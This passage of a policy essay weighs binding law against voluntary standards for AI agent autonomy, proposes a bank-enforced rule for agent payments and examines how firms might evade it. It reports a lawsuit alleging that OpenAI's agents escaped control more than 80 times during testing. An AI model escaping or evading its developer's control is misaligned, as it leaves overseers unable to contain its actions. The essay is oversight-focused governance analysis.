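Legal force and precision need to be assessed separately, as the EU AI Act and the pharmaceutical company MSD show. Article 14 of the Act has far greater legal force than MSD's internal requirement, but it doesn't tell a provider which safeguard to add when autonomy increases. MSD's staff know exactly which software they need before they can use the highest autonomy levels, though the company could drop that requirement at any time.

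### How autonomy can rise without a decision

Critics worry that voluntary, undefined steps let autonomy creep upward, as it did at the financial firms that gradually relaxed their approval requirements. Joshi and colleagues cite an account that responsibility at those firms was also split among teams. The product team owned the model, the engineers the infrastructure and the compliance staff the policy, so no team could reconstruct who had authorised a disputed action.

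If the invoice firm raised its approval threshold by 25% every quarter to save the clerk a little work, the threshold would be about $5,960 after two years, which is higher than the average large payment of $5,000. The firm would be much closer to Setting C. It would still be at "agent operates, human approves" on IMDA's scale and at Level 4 on the five-role scale, so a scheme that starts new safeguards only at the next level would not have required any.

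Critics also doubt that companies will keep voluntary commitments that become burdensome. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. Anthropic can fairly reply that it announced the change and gave its reasons. But if a company can withdraw a commitment under competitive pressure, the commitment is weakest when a safeguard would put the company at the greatest disadvantage.

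### The danger of fixing the wrong threshold

Defenders of flexible steps think early precision would lock in mistakes. Anthropic argues that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Its own record supports this, since it issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and a law based on the first would have included the ambiguous definition of doubled progress.

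Exact rules can also have bad side effects. An early version of the policy required tests every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late because its staff were improving the tests, and it later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval was probably sensible. Still, outsiders could not have identified the delay without an exact deadline, and Anthropic itself relaxed the requirement it had missed.

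As another solution, Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are adequate. It acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good risk assessment. A trusted third party can partly make up for a vague trigger, since the developer would no longer judge its own case. The third party would need enough expertise and independence, and both are scarce.

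The case for waiting is much stronger for frontier research than for ordinary business. Nobody knows which test will best measure a model that doesn't exist yet. But a bank can already count the payments that go out without a person's approval.

### Whether soft standards become binding

Defenders also expect voluntary standards to become binding in practice without new legislation. Customers can write them into contracts and tenders, insurers can make them conditions of cover, and courts can use them to decide whether a company was negligent.

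Contracts can turn a promise into a duty. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. But a binding contract can still be imprecise. If a public body required bidders to meet IMDA's "agent operates, human approves", the supplier could still choose which payments were large enough to need approval.

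Insurers can't enforce standards for a risk they won't cover. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), a November lawsuit by four non-profits, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face, is a more direct test. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

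*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

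The state is relying on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on negligence. The most important allegation for voluntary standards is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state wins on this point, a company's own policy will have had legal consequences, much as defenders predict. But this route works only against a company that has made a promise, and a vague promise is harder to prove false, so it could encourage companies to promise less.

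The nuisance claim doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns the danger that OpenAI's practices create. Neither claim requires the court to decide how autonomous the agents were or which safeguards their autonomy called for. The case is only weeks old, so it can't yet show what courts will accept. The non-profits' suit, which names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, uses the same unfair competition law.

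Florida included negligence and product liability claims in a suit against OpenAI in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The suit concerns harm to people who use ChatGPT, so even a win would do little to clarify how closely a firm must supervise an agent that makes payments.

Case law gives the defenders some support. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. The tribunal didn't need an AI standard to find that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the advice accurate, and it rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

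In a much older US case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs with no working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm. The court found the owners liable even though most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By the same reasoning, a court might treat IMDA's framework as evidence of what a careful firm would do, but still find a firm negligent even if it had followed the framework closely.

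Soft standards can therefore become binding, but mostly after someone has been harmed, and the trigger often stays as vague as before. SB 53 made OpenAI's framework enforceable without settling what "long-range autonomy" meant. If the invoice firm had to wait for a court to explain how carefully its clerk should have checked payments, the ruling might come years after the money was gone.

### A rule for the move from Setting B to Setting C

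A precise step is easier to write when someone outside the firm controls something the agent needs. For example, the invoice firm's bank could make the following rule legally binding, without new legislation, by including it in the contract for the agent's payment credential.

| Part | Text of the rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The firm must meet the conditions below before it sends more than $1,000 to one payee in a calendar month, or more than $36,000 to all payees in a day, without an employee's approval. Approval means that an employee has opened the individual payment and confirmed it with their own credential. |
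| Duty before the change | Over three months, a second employee rechecks 1,200 payments above $1,000 against the invoice, the order and the delivery record. The agent may have prepared no more than 10 of them wrongly. |
| Duty after the change | The agent may pay only listed suppliers, up to $20,000 a payment and $186,000 a day. By the end of the next working day, an employee checks five of the day's large payments, which the bank picks at random. |
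| Duty-holder | The finance director signs the request by name. Any successor must sign it within 30 days. |
| Evidence | The bank keeps its records of payments, limits and credentials. The firm keeps signed records of all checks for two years, where the agent can't alter them, and its outside auditor may inspect them. |
| Consequence | If the firm breaks a condition or can't produce a record within five working days, the bank restores the Setting B limits that day and keeps them for six months. |

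Two assessors could decide from the bank's records whether the rule applies, without having to agree on a definition of "agent" or a level of autonomy. The 25% increases described earlier would trigger the rule in the first quarter, so the finance director would have to sign off on the change.

If the recheck finds every error, an agent that gets 1 invoice in 200 wrong would pass the trial about 96% of the time. An agent that gets 1 in 100 wrong would pass about 35% of the time, and one that gets 1 in 50 wrong would almost never pass. At two minutes a payment, the trial would take about 40 hours. The daily checks would take a little over three hours a month, compared with the 13 hours the clerk now spends on large payments. If a sudden fault affected one large payment in five, the daily check would have about a two-thirds chance of finding it each day.

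Setting C can pass the trial and still be a bad idea. The firm would lose about $9,000 more a month than it does with a careful clerk, because the daily checks happen after the money has gone. The rule only makes sure that somebody with reliable figures decides to accept that loss.

A $1,000 figure would probably be much too low for a larger company, and defenders of flexibility could object that it is arbitrary. But the bank and its customer can openly negotiate a different figure, and both will know when it has changed.

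### How the firm might evade it

The simplest way for the firm to evade the rule is to stay in Setting B on paper, so that the rule is never triggered. It could keep a clerk who opens and confirms every large payment without reading it, or let a script do so with the clerk's credential.

The bank could respond by having the firm's auditor plant 20 false payments a month and ignoring the clerk's approvals if the clerk stops fewer than 12. A clerk who caught 90% of false payments would almost never fail this test. One who caught 40%, roughly the rate in the coding study described earlier, would fail in about 94% of months. A clerk who caught 60% would fail in about 40% of months, so mediocre checking could go unnoticed for a while.

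The firm could also split a $5,000 bill among five companies that belong to the same supplier. The $36,000 daily limit restricts this, because small payments already use about $24,000 of it on an average day. That leaves $240,000 a month for split bills, or 12% of the money that should go through the clerk. The bank could reduce that amount by treating companies with the same owner as one payee.

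Changes to the model are harder to prevent. The firm could pass the trial with an accurate model and then replace it with a cheaper one that makes more mistakes. The contract could require a recheck after each change, but the bank can't see which model the firm is using, so it would have to rely on the firm's own log and the auditor.

The firm could also move its account to a bank that doesn't impose the rule. A pact like the Chinese payments association's would make this harder, because it covers all the major licensed payment companies. A regulator could require every bank to adopt the rule, but it would then have to write exemptions for payroll, rent and other routine payments, and the firm might then classify its supplier payments as routine.
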